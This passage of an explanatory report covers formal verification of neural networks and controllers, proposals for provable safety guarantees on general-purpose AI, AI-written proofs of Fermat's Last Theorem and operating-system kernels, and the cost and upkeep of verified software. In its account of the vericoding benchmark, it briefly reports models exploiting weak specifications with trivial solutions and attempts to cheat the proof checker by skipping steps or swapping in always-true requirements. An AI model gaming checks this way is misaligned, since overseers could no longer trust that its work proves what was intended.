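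Rounding is another weakness. Many of the tools assume exact arithmetic, but a real network rounds its results as it runs, so a property proved to hold by a tiny margin could fail on a real computer.

Tools now settle the older problems much faster. When researchers first tried the collision-avoidance properties, each took from seconds to days, and some attempts never finished. In 2026 three tools settled all 186 of them within the two-minute limit, and the winner usually needed less than three seconds.

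The specifications have improved less. Each of the 18 proofs about VGG16 covers the neighbourhood of one photograph, so a user with a new photograph gets no guarantee. Doing better is hard. One of the sentence classifiers, for example, is meant to recognise when somebody asks whether a chatbot is human. Its designers reworded each question in several ways, used a language model to turn every version into 30 numbers, and took the smallest box that contained them all. A proof covers every point in the box, but a rewording that nobody thought of may fall outside it. The proof also doesn't cover the language model that produces the numbers.

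Many networks also lack the property. The tools disproved 61% of the sentence properties. In another benchmark, a network trained to be provably robust classified 83.5% of its test images correctly but was provably robust on only 66.0%. When the permitted change to each pixel was four times as large, the figures for a similar network were 57.2% and 35.5%.

### A neural controller in a physical system

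For a controller, what matters is where its decisions lead over time. If X₀ is the set of possible starting states and U is the set of unsafe states, the property is:

- From every state in X₀, and for every disturbance that the model allows, the system never enters U.

A certificate can prove this without following every possible path. The certificate for the hospital's fuel supply put an upper bound on the probability of failure. A barrier function is a certificate that rules out failure altogether, provided the model is right.

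For example, suppose a vaccine fridge must stay between 2°C and 8°C and starts between 3°C and 5°C. Each minute, heat leaking in raises the temperature T by some amount w between 0 and 0.5 degrees. The controller, a neural network with a single neuron, lowers T by u(T) = 0.25 × max(0, T − 4). The temperature a minute later is T′ = T + w − u(T).

The barrier function here is B(T) = |T − 4| − 2, which is zero or negative exactly when T is between 2 and 6. A checker has to confirm three facts:

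- B(T) ≤ 0 at every starting temperature.
- B(T) > 0 at every unsafe temperature.
- If B(T) ≤ 0, then B(T′) ≤ 0 for every w between 0 and 0.5.

The starting temperatures all lie between 2 and 6, and the unsafe ones all lie outside that range. To confirm that the temperature stays in the range from one minute to the next, the checker splits the problem at the point where the neuron switches on:

- If T is between 2 and 4, the neuron outputs 0. Then T′ = T + w, which is between 2 and 4.5.
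- If T is between 4 and 6, then T′ = 0.75T + 1 + w, which is between 4 and 6.

The fridge starts between 2°C and 6°C and therefore can never leave that range. But if somebody leaves the door open and w rises to 2, the temperature can go from 6°C to 7.5°C in a minute. The proof no longer applies, and the fridge would eventually warm to almost 12°C.

Real controllers are harder to verify because they deal with several changing quantities at once. *VeRecycle* (2025) describes certificates for a more general property, that a system will reach its target without entering an unsafe state, with at least a given probability. Certificates for neural controllers are difficult to construct by hand, so researchers often train a second network to act as the certificate. *Neural Continuous-Time Supermartingale Certificates* (2024) does this for an inverted pendulum, a pole that a controller has to keep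 upright, and then checks the certificate by calculating ranges.

A certificate is harder to check when it must prove a very low failure probability. To prove that a failure has at most a one-in-a-million chance, the usual kind of certificate must be a million times as large at the unsafe states as at the start. Such a steep function can change a lot between the points where a tool checks it, so the tool needs a very fine grid. *Policy Verification in Stochastic Dynamical Systems Using Logarithmic Neural Certificates* (Badings, Koops and colleagues, 2024) reduced this problem by using the certificate's logarithm, which rises by only about 14, and consistently proved success probabilities as high as 99.9999%.

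The number of changing quantities is a more serious limit. A grid with 100 points per quantity has 10,000 points for two quantities and a trillion for six. Tools can use a coarser grid where the proof is easy, but most published examples are still small. In the 2026 competition, one benchmark covered common control tasks with two to six changing quantities, using networks of 1,000 to 4,000 parameters. The winner proved six of the 12 properties and disproved the other six, with time limits averaging about 90 seconds.

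Another benchmark concerned the stability of a small drone that flies in two dimensions. Ladner and colleagues list the network at 275 parameters, and the winner proved 68 of the 80 properties and disproved the rest. To make the problem manageable, the designers had replaced the drone's physics with a small neural network trained to imitate it. The proofs therefore apply only to the imitation, and before anyone could rely on them for a real drone, they would need to establish a limit on how far the imitation can differ from the drone's real physics.

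Dividing a task into parts helps with larger tasks, but it weakens the guarantee. In *Compositional Policy Learning in Stochastic Control Systems with Formal Guarantees*, Žikelić, Lechner and Verma (2023) train a controller and a certificate for each part of a task and then combine them. If a task has ten parts and each succeeds with a probability of at least 99%, the guarantee for the whole task is only about 90%. They therefore also derived a tighter lower bound on the success probability from each certificate.

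### General-purpose AI and serious harm

A guarantee about a general-purpose AI might look like this:

- Under every plausible world model M, the probability that the AI causes serious harm is at most δ.

Somebody would have to define "serious harm", decide when an AI has caused it, and choose the plausible models. Dalrymple and colleagues propose an approach to this called guaranteed safe AI. It combines a world model, a safety specification and a verifier, which produces the guarantee. The paper's 17 authors include both directors of Safeguarded AI, and the programme's original plan follows the paper closely.

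A machine-learned simulator that nobody can inspect is at the weak end of the paper's scale for world models. Stronger versions include models that AI helps to write and experts then audit, and models proved consistent with the laws of physics. People are especially hard to model, so the paper suggests listing everything a person might do, without predicting what they will choose, and requiring the proof to cover every possibility. For a self-driving car, the model could let a pedestrian step in any direction at any time. The model would then need no psychology, but the car might have to stop whenever somebody stood near the kerb.

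The simplest safety specification relies on human judges' impressions, and the most ambitious is a complete account of everything people might want. Handwritten rules for limited properties fall between these, as do logical formulas in which a neural network is used to determine whether a word such as "injured" applies.

The authors consider ordinary testing too weak for the verifier. They want at least a known limit on what the verifier has not covered, and preferably a proved limit on the probability of failure. A few hundred lines of trusted code could check such a proof.

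The paper applies this scheme to self-driving cars, medical advice, DNA synthesis and stabilising the climate. It is a proposal and reports no finished proof about a general-purpose AI, so there is no network size or running time to compare with those above.

### Can the world model be accurate enough?

Andrew Dickson, in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, objects that proofs apply to systems of symbols and not to the physical world. Before the Perseverance rover landed on Mars in 2021, engineers used a verification tool to guarantee that bugs in the onboard software would not make it fail. But in an analysis Dickson cites, software accounts for only about a fifth of the risk that a Mars mission will fail, and the proof did not address the rest.

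Dalrymple and colleagues reply that a world model can include uncertainty about itself. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a plan proved safe for n steps will be safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. If ε is one in 1,000, this lower bound is about 90% for 100 steps but only 37% for 1,000. They therefore suggest approving an AI for short periods, monitoring it for signs that the model is wrong, and keeping a trusted backup system ready.

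The calculation is correct, but it needs a value for ε, which can come only from real-world experience. People have plenty of experience with fridges and trains, but very little with the rare disasters that a guarantee about advanced AI would have to cover.

They also argue, less convincingly, that an AI able to carry out dangerous plans reliably would show that accurate world models are possible. Such an AI needs to predict only the results of the plan it chooses, whereas a safety proof must cover everything the AI might do. The AI's knowledge could also be stored in a network that nobody can interpret.

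Steve Omohundro, who co-wrote the paper, defends the idea in the LessWrong discussion of Dickson's post. He points out that the known laws of physics cover everything in ordinary human experience, and that each branch of engineering has formal models based on them. Another commenter replies that nobody could use those laws to predict how water freezes under pressure without doing experiments. Both could be right, since engineers can rely on a model of steel after long testing but have no comparable model of how a new virus would affect people.

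### Can anyone define harm?

Dickson cites misinformation as an example. A genuine photograph can mislead people when somebody presents it out of context, so a specification would have to cover who sees a chatbot's answer and what they do with it. Dalrymple and colleagues accept much of this, and write that a robust definition of harmful advice would require a very detailed world model.

Proving that an AI meets a measurable substitute for safety may not be enough. Suppose the specification for a household robot limits how hard it can push a person. The robot could obey that limit and still endanger someone by leaving the gas on. A more capable AI is more likely to find such gaps while pursuing its task.

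One reply is to prove something narrower. The paper's examples include computers that nobody can log in to without the right credentials, and DNA synthesisers that cannot make certain pathogens. A critic of Dickson's post accuses him of ignoring these and attacking a much bolder proposal. But the paper also contains the bolder proposal, since its main DNA example involves rejecting any sequence that could help produce a substance harmful to human health.

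The narrow version is much easier to specify. The machine must never produce a sequence that matches an entry in a given list of dangerous sequences. This is a property of ordinary software and hardware. It would not stop someone from making a new pathogen that isn't on the list, or from ordering two harmless-looking fragments and joining them.

A commenter on LessWrong makes a similar distinction for software. Programmers can prove that a program never runs two motors in opposite directions at once, but they can't even specify that it never triggers an unknown bug in somebody else's database, because they would first have to describe every way other systems could go wrong.

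Dalrymple and colleagues also reply that AI could suggest specifications and look for cases where two of them conflict. This could reveal many mistakes, but people would still have to decide which specification was right.

### Can anyone measure the inputs?

Even a perfect model needs data on the current state of the world. Dickson notes that researchers at Google mapped about a millionth of a human brain and produced 1.4 petabytes of data. At that rate, a whole brain would take 1.4 million petabytes. A 2022 simulation of a single, unusually simple cell covered only 20 minutes of its life, and a human body has an estimated 36 trillion cells.

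Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge the problem in a footnote. They propose to infer the missing facts from data and allow for the remaining uncertainty. Dickson considers this inadequate, and for a human body it probably is, but it works well for simpler systems. Its success depends on how strongly small errors affect the outcome. If the fridge's thermometer could be wrong by up to one degree, the proof for 2°C to 6°C would fail, but a similar proof would work for 2°C to 7°C. With an error of three degrees, the fridge could become too warm and no proof would be possible.

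Buyers have a different measurement problem, because they need to know that a proof applies to the machine they are using. Dickson argues that this would require continual physical inspections, and that the user of an online chatbot could not check at all. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest hardware that erases its secret keys when it detects tampering, so that the machine could no longer identify itself as the approved one. This would help with later tampering, but the buyer would still have to trust the factory.

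### Are there limits in principle?

Some objections are mathematical. *Limitations on Safe, Trusted, Artificial General Intelligence* (Panigrahy and Sharan, 2025) shows that a system cannot be safe, trusted and generally intelligent at once. It defines a safe system as one that never makes a false claim, trust as the assumption that the system is safe, and artificial general intelligence as always matching or exceeding human capability. These definitions are very strict. The result would not apply to a system that fell short of people on a few tasks, and such a system could still have useful guarantees.

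Young argues in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety* that attempts to specify correct behaviour face fundamental limits. One argument is that even simplified forms of semantic self-verification are NP-complete, which means no known method can solve every large case quickly. But this concerns the hardest cases, and practical ones may be much easier. One benchmark in the 2026 competition turned 100 random examples of an NP-complete problem, each with up to 100 variables, into neural networks, and four tools solved all of the examples.

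*Formal Verification is Overrated*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, supports using AI to write verified software, but not as a substitute for work on the safety of AI itself. A developer who offered only verified tools instead of generally capable AI would also be commercially uncompetitive.

### How much work would each take?

The table compares the four kinds of property with seL4 and Line 14. The last column gives the main quantity needed to estimate the cost.

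| Property | Fair guide to effort | Published effort | Quantity needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary software around an AI | seL4 or Line 14, depending on the software | 8 person-years for a second kernel like seL4 | Length of the specification and its proof |
| A trained network's answers | Neither | At most 148 machine-hours for 3,618 properties | Number of properties that would cover real use |
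| A neural controller | Line 14, for the modelling only | 4.6 person-years for Canarsie, about half of it on the formal model | Number of changing quantities and the model's error |
| No serious harm from a general-purpose AI | Neither | No estimate from Dalrymple and colleagues | Size of the world model and the definition of harm |

seL4 is the better guide for a sandbox or server that handles many requests at once, and Line 14 for a simple program that repeats the same steps in order. A small sandbox might need much less work than a kernel, as the browser sandbox RockSalt did.

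Computers do nearly all the proving for trained networks. The competition limited each tool to about 148 hours of computing across all its benchmarks, which is trivial compared with the person-years spent on seL4. Hard properties can still take a lot of computing. In one set of 60,000 robustness properties, α,β-CROWN failed to settle 2,994 within 1,000 seconds each, and those attempts alone took up to 35 days of computing.

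Building the tools may no longer take much work. Two people built Vibecheck, the runner-up in 2026, in two months with the AI programming tool Claude Code. That is at most four person-months, although they drew on methods that other researchers had published over many years. How much work the specification would take is unknown. If a robustness proof covers one photograph, nobody can say how many proofs would make an image classifier safe to use.

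Line 14 is a fair guide to how much work it takes to model a controller's environment when engineers have designed that environment, as they have on a railway. An estimate based on it would probably be too low for roads or hospitals, where they haven't. Line 14 is also a poor guide to proving a neural network controller, because nobody designs the network's individual weights in small, provable steps.

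The closest thing to a figure for broad claims about harm is Dickson's rough estimate that experts have already spent millions of person-hours on the underlying physics, biology, brain mapping and proof systems. At 1,700 hours a year, one million person-hours is about 590 person-years, the most that Safeguarded AI's entire budget would buy at the general rate. AI has since become much better at proving theorems, but Dickson's main concern was the modelling and specification needed before a proof can begin.

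## How far has AI lowered the price of a proof?

AI can now write a proof in days that mathematicians expected to take years, for roughly the cost of employing one or two people for a year. The saving on a complete verified system is much smaller, because people still have to decide what the system should do and write it down precisely. At Roissy, the software would have cost only about 27% less if the proofs had been free.

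### Short programs in 2025

Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025), in *A benchmark for vericoding*, measured how well AI models of the time could write small proved programs. "Vericoding" is their word for giving a model a formal specification and asking it for both the code and the proof. They collected 12,504 specifications and kept 10,868 after quality checks. Some came from existing collections of verified programs, and AI translated others from programming exercises or software documentation.

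One task asks for a function that adds two binary numbers, each stored as a list of 0s and 1s. If value(v) is the number that the list v represents, the requirement is:

- For all valid lists v and w, add(v, w) is a valid list, and value(add(v, w)) = value(v) + value(w).

On most tasks, the models had five attempts, and they received the checker's error messages after each failure. The tasks used three languages, Dafny, Verus and Lean. Dafny and Verus pass proof obligations to an automatic prover, much as Atelier B does. In Lean, the model has to write the proof itself, as the seL4 team did in Isabelle.

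| Language | Tasks | Solved by the best single model | Solved by at least one of nine models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dafny | 2,334 | 68% | 82% |
| Verus | 2,166 | 31% | 44% |
| Lean | 2,361 | 18% | 27% |

People usually quote the figures in the last column, but a buyer with one model would have got the results in the column before it. Verus was harder than Dafny partly because it checks programs in Rust, where proofs must handle the limits of machine integers such as the car park's 8-bit counter. Bursuc and colleagues suggest that the models did badly in Lean because the Lean they were trained on was mostly mathematics.

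On an older set of 782 Dafny programs, where the code already existed and only the proof was missing, the best score by a single model rose from 68% in June 2024 to 89% a year or so later. (The nine models together reached 96%, but that can't fairly be compared with one model's 68%.)

These scores are a starting point, since the models are now more than a year old and most of the tasks need fewer than 100 lines of code. When the team inspected a small sample of the successful programs, about 9% of the specifications were too weak and another 15% were poor translations, so roughly a quarter of the sample proved something other than what someone had intended. That problem has probably changed less than the scores have.

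When a Dafny specification was weak, the models gave trivial solutions that satisfied it. A human programmer would usually have written the sensible program anyway, so a weak specification does more damage when AI writes the code. The team also had to guard against cheating, such as telling the checker to skip a step or replacing the requirement with one that is always true.

### Fermat's Last Theorem

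Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ for any whole number n above 2. Andrew Wiles published a 129-page proof in 1995. Formalising the proof means rewriting it so that a computer can check every step, including the many that mathematicians leave out.

In September 2026 Anthropic published the first complete formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Dozens of agents running its AI model Claude wrote the proof in 11 days. The run began on 7 August, according to the timeline in Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean*. One researcher gave the agents occasional instructions, such as which theorem to finish first. The proof has 13 million lines of Lean and uses 29,500 intermediate theorems.

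Several earlier attempts had failed because the agents lost track of what they had already done. The agents succeeded after moving to Prove2Me, a platform that records which theorems depend on which, so that an agent can look up what to prove next. ARIA's planned database for AI agents has a similar purpose.

Two months later, special software of this kind looked less necessary. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes an experiment in which 1,000 agents proved the theorem again in 28.7 hours, with no researcher directing them. They shared their work through an ordinary database and a standard system for managing code. They had a head start, because Anthropic gave them a list of 60 statements to prove, the definitions those statements use and 47 lemmas from the first proof.

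Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, has a public grant to formalise the same theorem. In *FLT* (2026), a post on his blog Xena, he puts the grant at £1m over five years and wonders whether Anthropic spent more. Companies charge for AI by the token, a fragment of a word. The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* roughly estimates that six billion output tokens would cost $300,000 at the list price of a similar Claude model. The table repeats this calculation for the second run at $40 per million output tokens, the price given in Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

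| | First run | Second run | Imperial grant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 11 days | 28.7 hours | 5 years |
| Lines of Lean | 13 million | about 1.9 million | – |
| Output tokens | 6 billion | about 2 billion | – |
| Cost | £225,000 | £60,000 | £1m |

If a person-year costs £100,000 to £250,000, the first run cost about as much as one or two person-years of work, and the second about as much as a quarter to a little over half of a person-year. The grant would pay for 4 to 10 person-years.

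The AI figures cover only the tokens the agents wrote, but the tokens they read are billed too. If the agents had read ten tokens for every one they wrote, at the full price of $8 per million tokens read, the second run would have cost three times as much. The figures also exclude the cost of staff, of developing Prove2Me, and of Mathlib, the large public library of Lean proofs that both runs built on. The failed attempts probably added to the cost too. But Anthropic's own costs were presumably below its list prices.

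The grant also pays for different work. Buzzard promised only to reduce the theorem to results known in the 1980s, and Anthropic's proof goes further than that. But he also promised to add basic objects from modern number theory to Mathlib, and to write a document that helps people explore the modern proof. Anthropic's agents followed an older version of the argument, and Buzzard doubts that the company will write such a document.

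Other people can't easily build on the new proof through Mathlib either. The Next Web reports that the library does not accept reviews by AI, that its reviewers are reluctant to read AI-written code, and that about 3,000 proposed changes were already open. People can know that the theorem is true without reading 13 million lines, but someone has to understand a proof before adding it to a library that others will maintain.

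Buzzard's own check was fairly quick. He compiled the code and ran a standard tool that compares the theorem proved with the theorem intended. To rule out tricks, he also had an agent list every line that was neither a definition nor a proof, and he then read the hundred or so lines it found.

### The classification of finite simple groups

A larger project followed in October. Finite simple groups are the building blocks of finite symmetry, as prime numbers are of whole numbers. The proof that mathematicians have a complete list of them fills about 15,000 pages by about 100 authors. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes how staff at Axiom Math, an AI company, directed dozens of agents that formalised the proof in 24 days and 43.1 million lines of Lean.

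This took more human help than "24 days" suggests. *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean* (Cureton, Ilin and colleagues) lists 31 contributors, four of them as the core team. If all 31 had worked full time for the 24 days, they would have put in about two person-years, including about three person-months from the core team. Any work on the plan before the agents started would be extra.

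The computing cost can only be guessed, but at the tokens per line and prices of the two Fermat runs, 43.1 million lines would cost between $1m and $2m, again counting only output tokens.

Both projects produced far more proof than any verified piece of software has needed. The seL4 team wrote about 13,000 lines of code and proof per person-year, and at that rate 13 million lines would take 1,000 person-years. This figure overstates the work the AI replaced, because AI can write much longer proofs than necessary. The second proof of Fermat's theorem was a seventh as long as the first, and would take about 140 person-years at the same rate.

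### Can AI verify an operating system?

Researchers have tested AI on seL4's proofs by hiding the proof of a theorem and asking a model to write a new one. A small model trained for this task proved 52% of 660 theorems from across the seL4 proofs, compared with 27% for earlier attempts. A more recent system, which combines a language model with Isabelle's automatic tools, proved up to 78% of the theorems in another seL4 test.

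An AI system that scores 78% may save much less than 78% of the work, because the theorems it fails to prove may be the ones that take longest. Suppose a project has 100 theorems, of which 78 take an engineer an hour each and 22 take 40 hours each. A system that proves only the 78 easy ones saves 78 hours out of 958, or about 8%. The tests also supply the statement of every theorem, whereas the seL4 team had to work out which invariants the kernel relied on. And because the proofs are public, some of them may have been in a model's training data.

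A better test is to have AI verify a kernel from scratch. Researchers have done this with xv6, a simple Unix-like kernel with 6,657 lines of C and assembly, somewhat fewer than seL4 has. Their AI agents verified it and found 11 bugs in the process.

In some ways this proof is more ambitious than the original 2009 proof of seL4. The xv6 kernel includes a file system and can run on several processors at once, while the seL4 proof applied only to single-processor machines. The researchers also modelled the hardware in much more detail, including memory translation, interrupts, devices that write directly to memory, and power failures. People find it tedious to reason about such details, which is one reason earlier teams preferred to assume that these parts of the hardware worked. Part of the benefit of cheaper proof may therefore be proofs that make fewer assumptions for the same price.

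### How mathematics differs from software

Kernels are still a better guide than Fermat's theorem to what ARIA's teams will face. The specification of Fermat's theorem fits on one line, and mathematicians have agreed on it for centuries. If an agent states an intermediate theorem badly, the mistake may waste time but can't make the final theorem false. The specification of seL4 has 4,900 lines, and a mistake in any of them could leave a flaw in the kernel even though the proof is correct.

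The agents also had books and papers to follow, 715 of them in Axiom's project, whereas new software has no published proof to copy. This difference may come to matter less, since Anthropic reports that recent AI-driven work on the Riemann hypothesis produced new mathematics. Proofs about software also tend to be long and repetitive rather than deep, which should suit AI.

Errors in the source material are also easier to handle in mathematics than in software verification. Axiom's team had to resolve 34 noteworthy differences between the published arguments and what could be proved, but they knew throughout what they were trying to prove, so any valid proof would do. When the seL4 team found that the code and the specification disagreed, they had to decide which was right, because a proof checker can't determine that.

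A mathematical proof rests on a few axioms (three, in the case of Anthropic's proof), while a proof about software also rests on a description of the machine. In *Two interfaces for seL4 kernel verification*, Sison describes work to prove that programs running on seL4 can't learn secrets from small differences in timing. The proof depends entirely on a new contract between hardware and software, which somebody has to write and chip makers have to keep. Sison adds that verified programs still lack a suitable abstract description of seL4's system calls to rely on, so the seL4 researchers still have specifications to write more than 15 years after the first proof.

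Finally, software changes in a way that theorems don't, and its proofs then have to be repaired. Those repairs were so expensive on seL4 that AI may help more with this part of software verification than it does in mathematics. If agents can prove a theorem as hard as Fermat's twice in four months, a software team may be able to pay for a new proof instead of repairing the old one.

### What if proof were free?

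Proof took about 27% of the effort at Roissy. If it had been free, the software would have cost about 73% as much, a reduction by a factor of about 1.4. In general, if proof is a share p of the cost, free proof reduces the cost by a factor of 1/(1 − p). A project that spends 90% of its money on a world model and a specification would therefore save at most 10%.

The Roissy figure is low partly because software already did most of the proving. AI could have saved engineers only the work of proving the remaining 3% of the obligations and the time they spent investigating failures.

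People did the proofs on seL4, so automating them would have saved more effort there. The project took 22.7 person-years, including 11 for the two refinement proofs. Without that proof work it would have taken 11.7, a reduction by a factor of 1.9. The seL4 team estimated that a second, similar kernel would take 8 person-years. If its proofs required no human effort, only the 2 person-years for building it would remain, a reduction by a factor of 4.

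The price of AI proofs hardly changes these results. If the seL4 proofs had cost as much as the first Fermat run, at most about 2.3 person-years, the project would still have been cheaper by a factor of 1.6.

AI can also safely take on some of the work besides proving, because a proof will expose any mistakes. According to the Atelier B slides, proof at Roissy fully covers the step from the abstract model to the concrete one, so it doesn't matter who or what writes the concrete model. The same is true of seL4's C code. The second row of the table therefore treats this work as free too, along with seL4's proof tools, which a later project could reuse or ask AI to extend. The third row also assumes that AI halves the cost of design, specification and abstract modelling.

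| Work that AI saves | Roissy becomes cheaper by a factor of | seL4 becomes cheaper by a factor of |
|---|---|---|
| Proof | 1.4 | 1.9 |
| Proof, code and tools | 1.7 | 9 |
| Proof, code, tools and half of the design, specification and modelling | 2.5 | 18 |

The larger seL4 figures overstate the savings. Project management, warm-up and finalisation took 21% of the effort at Roissy, so even if AI did the rest for free, the project's cost would fall by a factor of less than 5. The seL4 breakdown doesn't list such work separately, and it counts some specification work as proof. If a quarter of the effort on the first refinement went into deciding what the kernel should do, the factor in the first row falls from 1.9 to 1.7.

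Tools account for most of the jump from 1.9 to 9, because they took almost as much work as the proofs. So a funder who has to invent new tools will save much less than one who can use existing ones, unless AI also makes tools cheap to build. The neural-network verifier Vibecheck was developed quickly, which suggests that AI can do this, at least where researchers have already published the methods.

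All of these figures compare a project's original cost with the cost of doing it again. They leave out projects that nobody would have started at the old price, where cheaper proof may matter most.

### Can AI write the specification?

The third row of the table depends on AI being able to help people say what they want. In *Intent Formalization* (2026), Lahiri, a researcher at Microsoft, considers this the main obstacle to reliable AI-written software and gives the example of a user who asks for a program to remove duplicates from a list. For the list 1, 2, 3, 2, 4, this could mean keeping one copy of each number, which gives 1, 2, 3, 4, or removing every number that appears more than once, which gives 1, 3, 4. AI could write a program for either meaning and prove it correct, but only the user knows which meaning is right.

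The binary addition task has a similar problem. Its definition of value(v) treats the first digit as the units, so the list 0, 1, 1 represents 6, although most people would read 011 as 3. Someone who used the proved function to add 011 and 001 in ordinary notation would expect 4 but could get 0101, which they would read as 5, even though the proof is correct.

The agents that formalised Fermat's theorem avoided this problem because they started from complete texts. Lahiri likewise distinguishes translating a complete text from working out what somebody meant by a short request that leaves most cases open.

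One way to check a specification is to try it on examples before anybody writes the program. Each example is an input with its correct output. A specification is sound for those examples if it accepts all the correct outputs, and complete if it also rejects the outputs after someone has deliberately spoiled them. Lahiri applies the idea to a specification, written by GPT-4, for finding the elements that two lists share:

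- Every element of the result is in both lists, and the result contains no element twice.

Expert reviewers had labelled this specification strong. For the lists [1, 2, 3] and [2, 3, 4], it accepts the correct result, [2, 3], so it is sound for this example. But it also accepts an empty list substituted for that result, because an empty list contains no wrong elements and no repeats. The fix is to require that an element is in the result if and only if it is in both lists. In the full evaluation, this kind of automatic check found five faulty specifications or labels that people had missed.

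The method still needs somebody to supply correct examples, and a specification that passes a few of them may fail on others. Specifications that refer to every possible value, as most useful ones do, are also hard for a computer to test. Nearly all the results so far are for small, self-contained functions, and Lahiri asks what a specification for a machine-learning pipeline would even look like.

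There is still good evidence that AI can help. Lahiri reports that when models turned descriptions of Java functions into checkable statements about their results, the statements caught one in eight of the real bugs in a standard collection, including some an established tool had missed. Another system, TiCoder, uses AI to look for inputs on which different readings of a request would give different results, then asks the user which result is right. In a study of 15 professional developers, TiCoder raised the share of AI-written code they judged correctly from 40% to 84%.

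That is a large improvement in accuracy, but it doesn't show how much time AI would save on a large specification, so the halved modelling cost in the table is a guess. The saving could be larger if AI also takes over much of the reading and questioning that goes into a model, or smaller because people would have to check specifications they didn't write. At Roissy, inspecting the abstract model took 9% of the effort on that model, even though the company's own engineers had written it.

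AI seems most useful where people have already described in detail what they want. The 3DGen system turned the published standards for 20 network data formats into formal descriptions, from which other software generated proved programs for reading the data. Roissy's engineers also had 230 pages of specification documents to work from. ARIA's SSH example likewise starts from a published standard, but nobody has written a comparable document for what a general-purpose AI must never do.

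## Do programmes of three or four years leave enough time?

Three and a half years is probably long enough to complete a proof, but both landmark projects took much longer to reach everyday use.

| | SACEM to Line 14 | seL4 | Safeguarded AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work starts | 1980s | April 2005 | Mid-2024 |
| First proof | By 1989, on SACEM | July 2009 | Due by November 2027 in cybersecurity |
| First use | 1989 for SACEM, October 1998 for Line 14 | Test flight in July 2015, in service by April 2020 | – |
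| Founding money ends | About 1998 | May 2021 | End of 2027 |

The programme behind Atelier B provided the initial funding for the railway work and lasted five years, assuming it began in 1993. The Australian government initially funded seL4 through its general support for the research group, which continued for almost 12 years after the first proof.

The main seL4 project took 51 months, nine more than Safeguarded AI will have. Adoption was slow after that. Three years after the proof, *L4.verified 3 years later* (Klein, 2012) still described customers' products as prototypes, including safety monitors for mines. iTnews' *Data61, Linux Foundation launch seL4 open source foundation* reports that the kernel had reached defence and aerospace systems by 2020.

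Nine years passed between SACEM's entry into service and the opening of Line 14. According to *Formal development of software in railways safety critical systems* (Dehbonei and Mejia, 1994), GEC Alsthom spent part of that time building tools because for a long time nobody sold any that were good enough. The largest system it had built with those tools by 1994 had about 19,000 lines of Ada, whereas Line 14 needed 86,000.

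### Keeping a proof up to date

As of 2016, RATP had never had to modify Line 14's software, so its proof needed little upkeep. seL4 has kept changing. *Proof Robustness in the seL4 verification* (Klein and Kolanski, 2021) lists three reasons for revising its proofs: changes to the code, changes to the proofs themselves (for example, to cover a new property), and new versions of the proof assistant. By 2021 the proofs covered three processor designs and had grown from 200,000 lines to a million. *A Million Lines of Proof About a Moving Target* (Andronick, 2019) explains that "the seL4 proof" is really many proofs about different versions of the kernel.

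The first 200,000 lines took about 20 person-years, including work on the tools. At that rate, the extra 800,000 lines would have taken about 80 person-years. This estimate is probably too high, since most of the tools already existed and a proof for a new processor can reuse much of an old one, but it also leaves out the work of rewriting existing lines.

The amount of proof work a change requires depends mainly on how many invariants it alters. Suppose a kernel has 80 invariants and 50 operations. A new operation that changes nothing else adds 80 proof obligations. But if a feature alters 20 of the invariants, engineers must prove those 20 again for all 50 operations, which is 1,000 obligations.

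One new system call that the seL4 team added, which combined several existing ones, took a day to write and less than a person-week to prove. Another feature, which gave programs single-use permissions to answer messages, took a person-year. The kernel had to create and delete these permissions on the fly, but the existing proofs relied on tight limits on when it could do either.

In a post to the seL4 mailing list, Gerwin Klein (2015) described the upkeep as significant but sustainable. He called predicting the cost of a new proof "a bit of a black art". Anyone who wanted a verified feature that the team had not planned would have to pay for it. The expense also discourages improvements. *QED at Large* (2020), a survey of proof engineering, quotes two of the kernel's developers, who called its verification "a powerful disincentive to changing the kernel".

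AI may remove much of this disincentive. Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026), in *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, describe the verification of the xv6 kernel, which took 102 days with AI agents. Repairing the proof after each of 26 kernel updates took a median of 35 minutes of agent time and at most 12.2 hours. Kaashoek and Zeldovich have also moved the whole proof, about 1.6 million lines, from Rocq to Lean, so a funder's early choice of proof assistant may now matter less.

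Other results are less encouraging. *VerusWeave* (2026) tested AI agents on programs that do several things at once. The agents filled 75% to 85% of isolated gaps in proofs, but completed only 29% to 47% of the tasks that covered a whole module. There were only 17 of those larger tasks, and the agents had to restore missing proof, which differs somewhat from adapting a proof to new code.

*AI-Assisted Completion of CertiGC Proofs* (2026) describes work closer to ordinary maintenance. A change to a garbage collector, a program that recycles unused memory, had invalidated one of its invariants. An AI agent helped repair the proofs under human supervision, and useful work remained even after the checker accepted the main theorem.

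### How seL4 lost its public backing

In 2015 the seL4 group became part of Data61, the digital research arm of Australia's national science agency, CSIRO. CSIRO decided in May 2021 to disband the group. iTnews' *Data61 dismantles research group behind seL4 secure OS* reports that staff would move to AI projects or lose their jobs. A spokesperson called the group's field "a mature area of technology" that was "now well supported outside the organisation".

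In *Dishonest and Contradictory* (2021), the group's founder, Heiser, disputes almost every reason CSIRO gave. He writes that the group had been the largest in Data61, but that CSIRO had let it shrink to about 14 staff, plus six at the University of New South Wales (UNSW), by not replacing people who left. Projects ran late as a result. After the announcement, one partner cancelled a multi-million-dollar project that it had already mostly paid for.

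Heiser was defending his own group, but he cited plenty of unfinished research. In *Trustworthy Systems Research is Done* (2021), he writes that the team knew how to verify seL4 for machines with several processors but had no money to do that, or to develop a way of proving that programs meet their deadlines. CSIRO also returned US Air Force money that was supporting work on secrets leaking through timing.

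CSIRO was partly right about outside support. UNSW paid for the group until the end of 2021, and other funders followed:

- The Australian Research Council paid for a security proof covering RISC-V, a newer processor design, according to Trustworthy Systems.
- Australia's defence department funded Laot, a project to protect critical infrastructure.
- The Swiss company Neutrality signed a research agreement to protect humanitarian organisations' communications.

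Klein and Kolanski had meanwhile started a company, Proofcraft, betting that maintaining such proofs could be a business. The seL4 Foundation, a non-profit set up in 2020, also raises money from companies that use the kernel.

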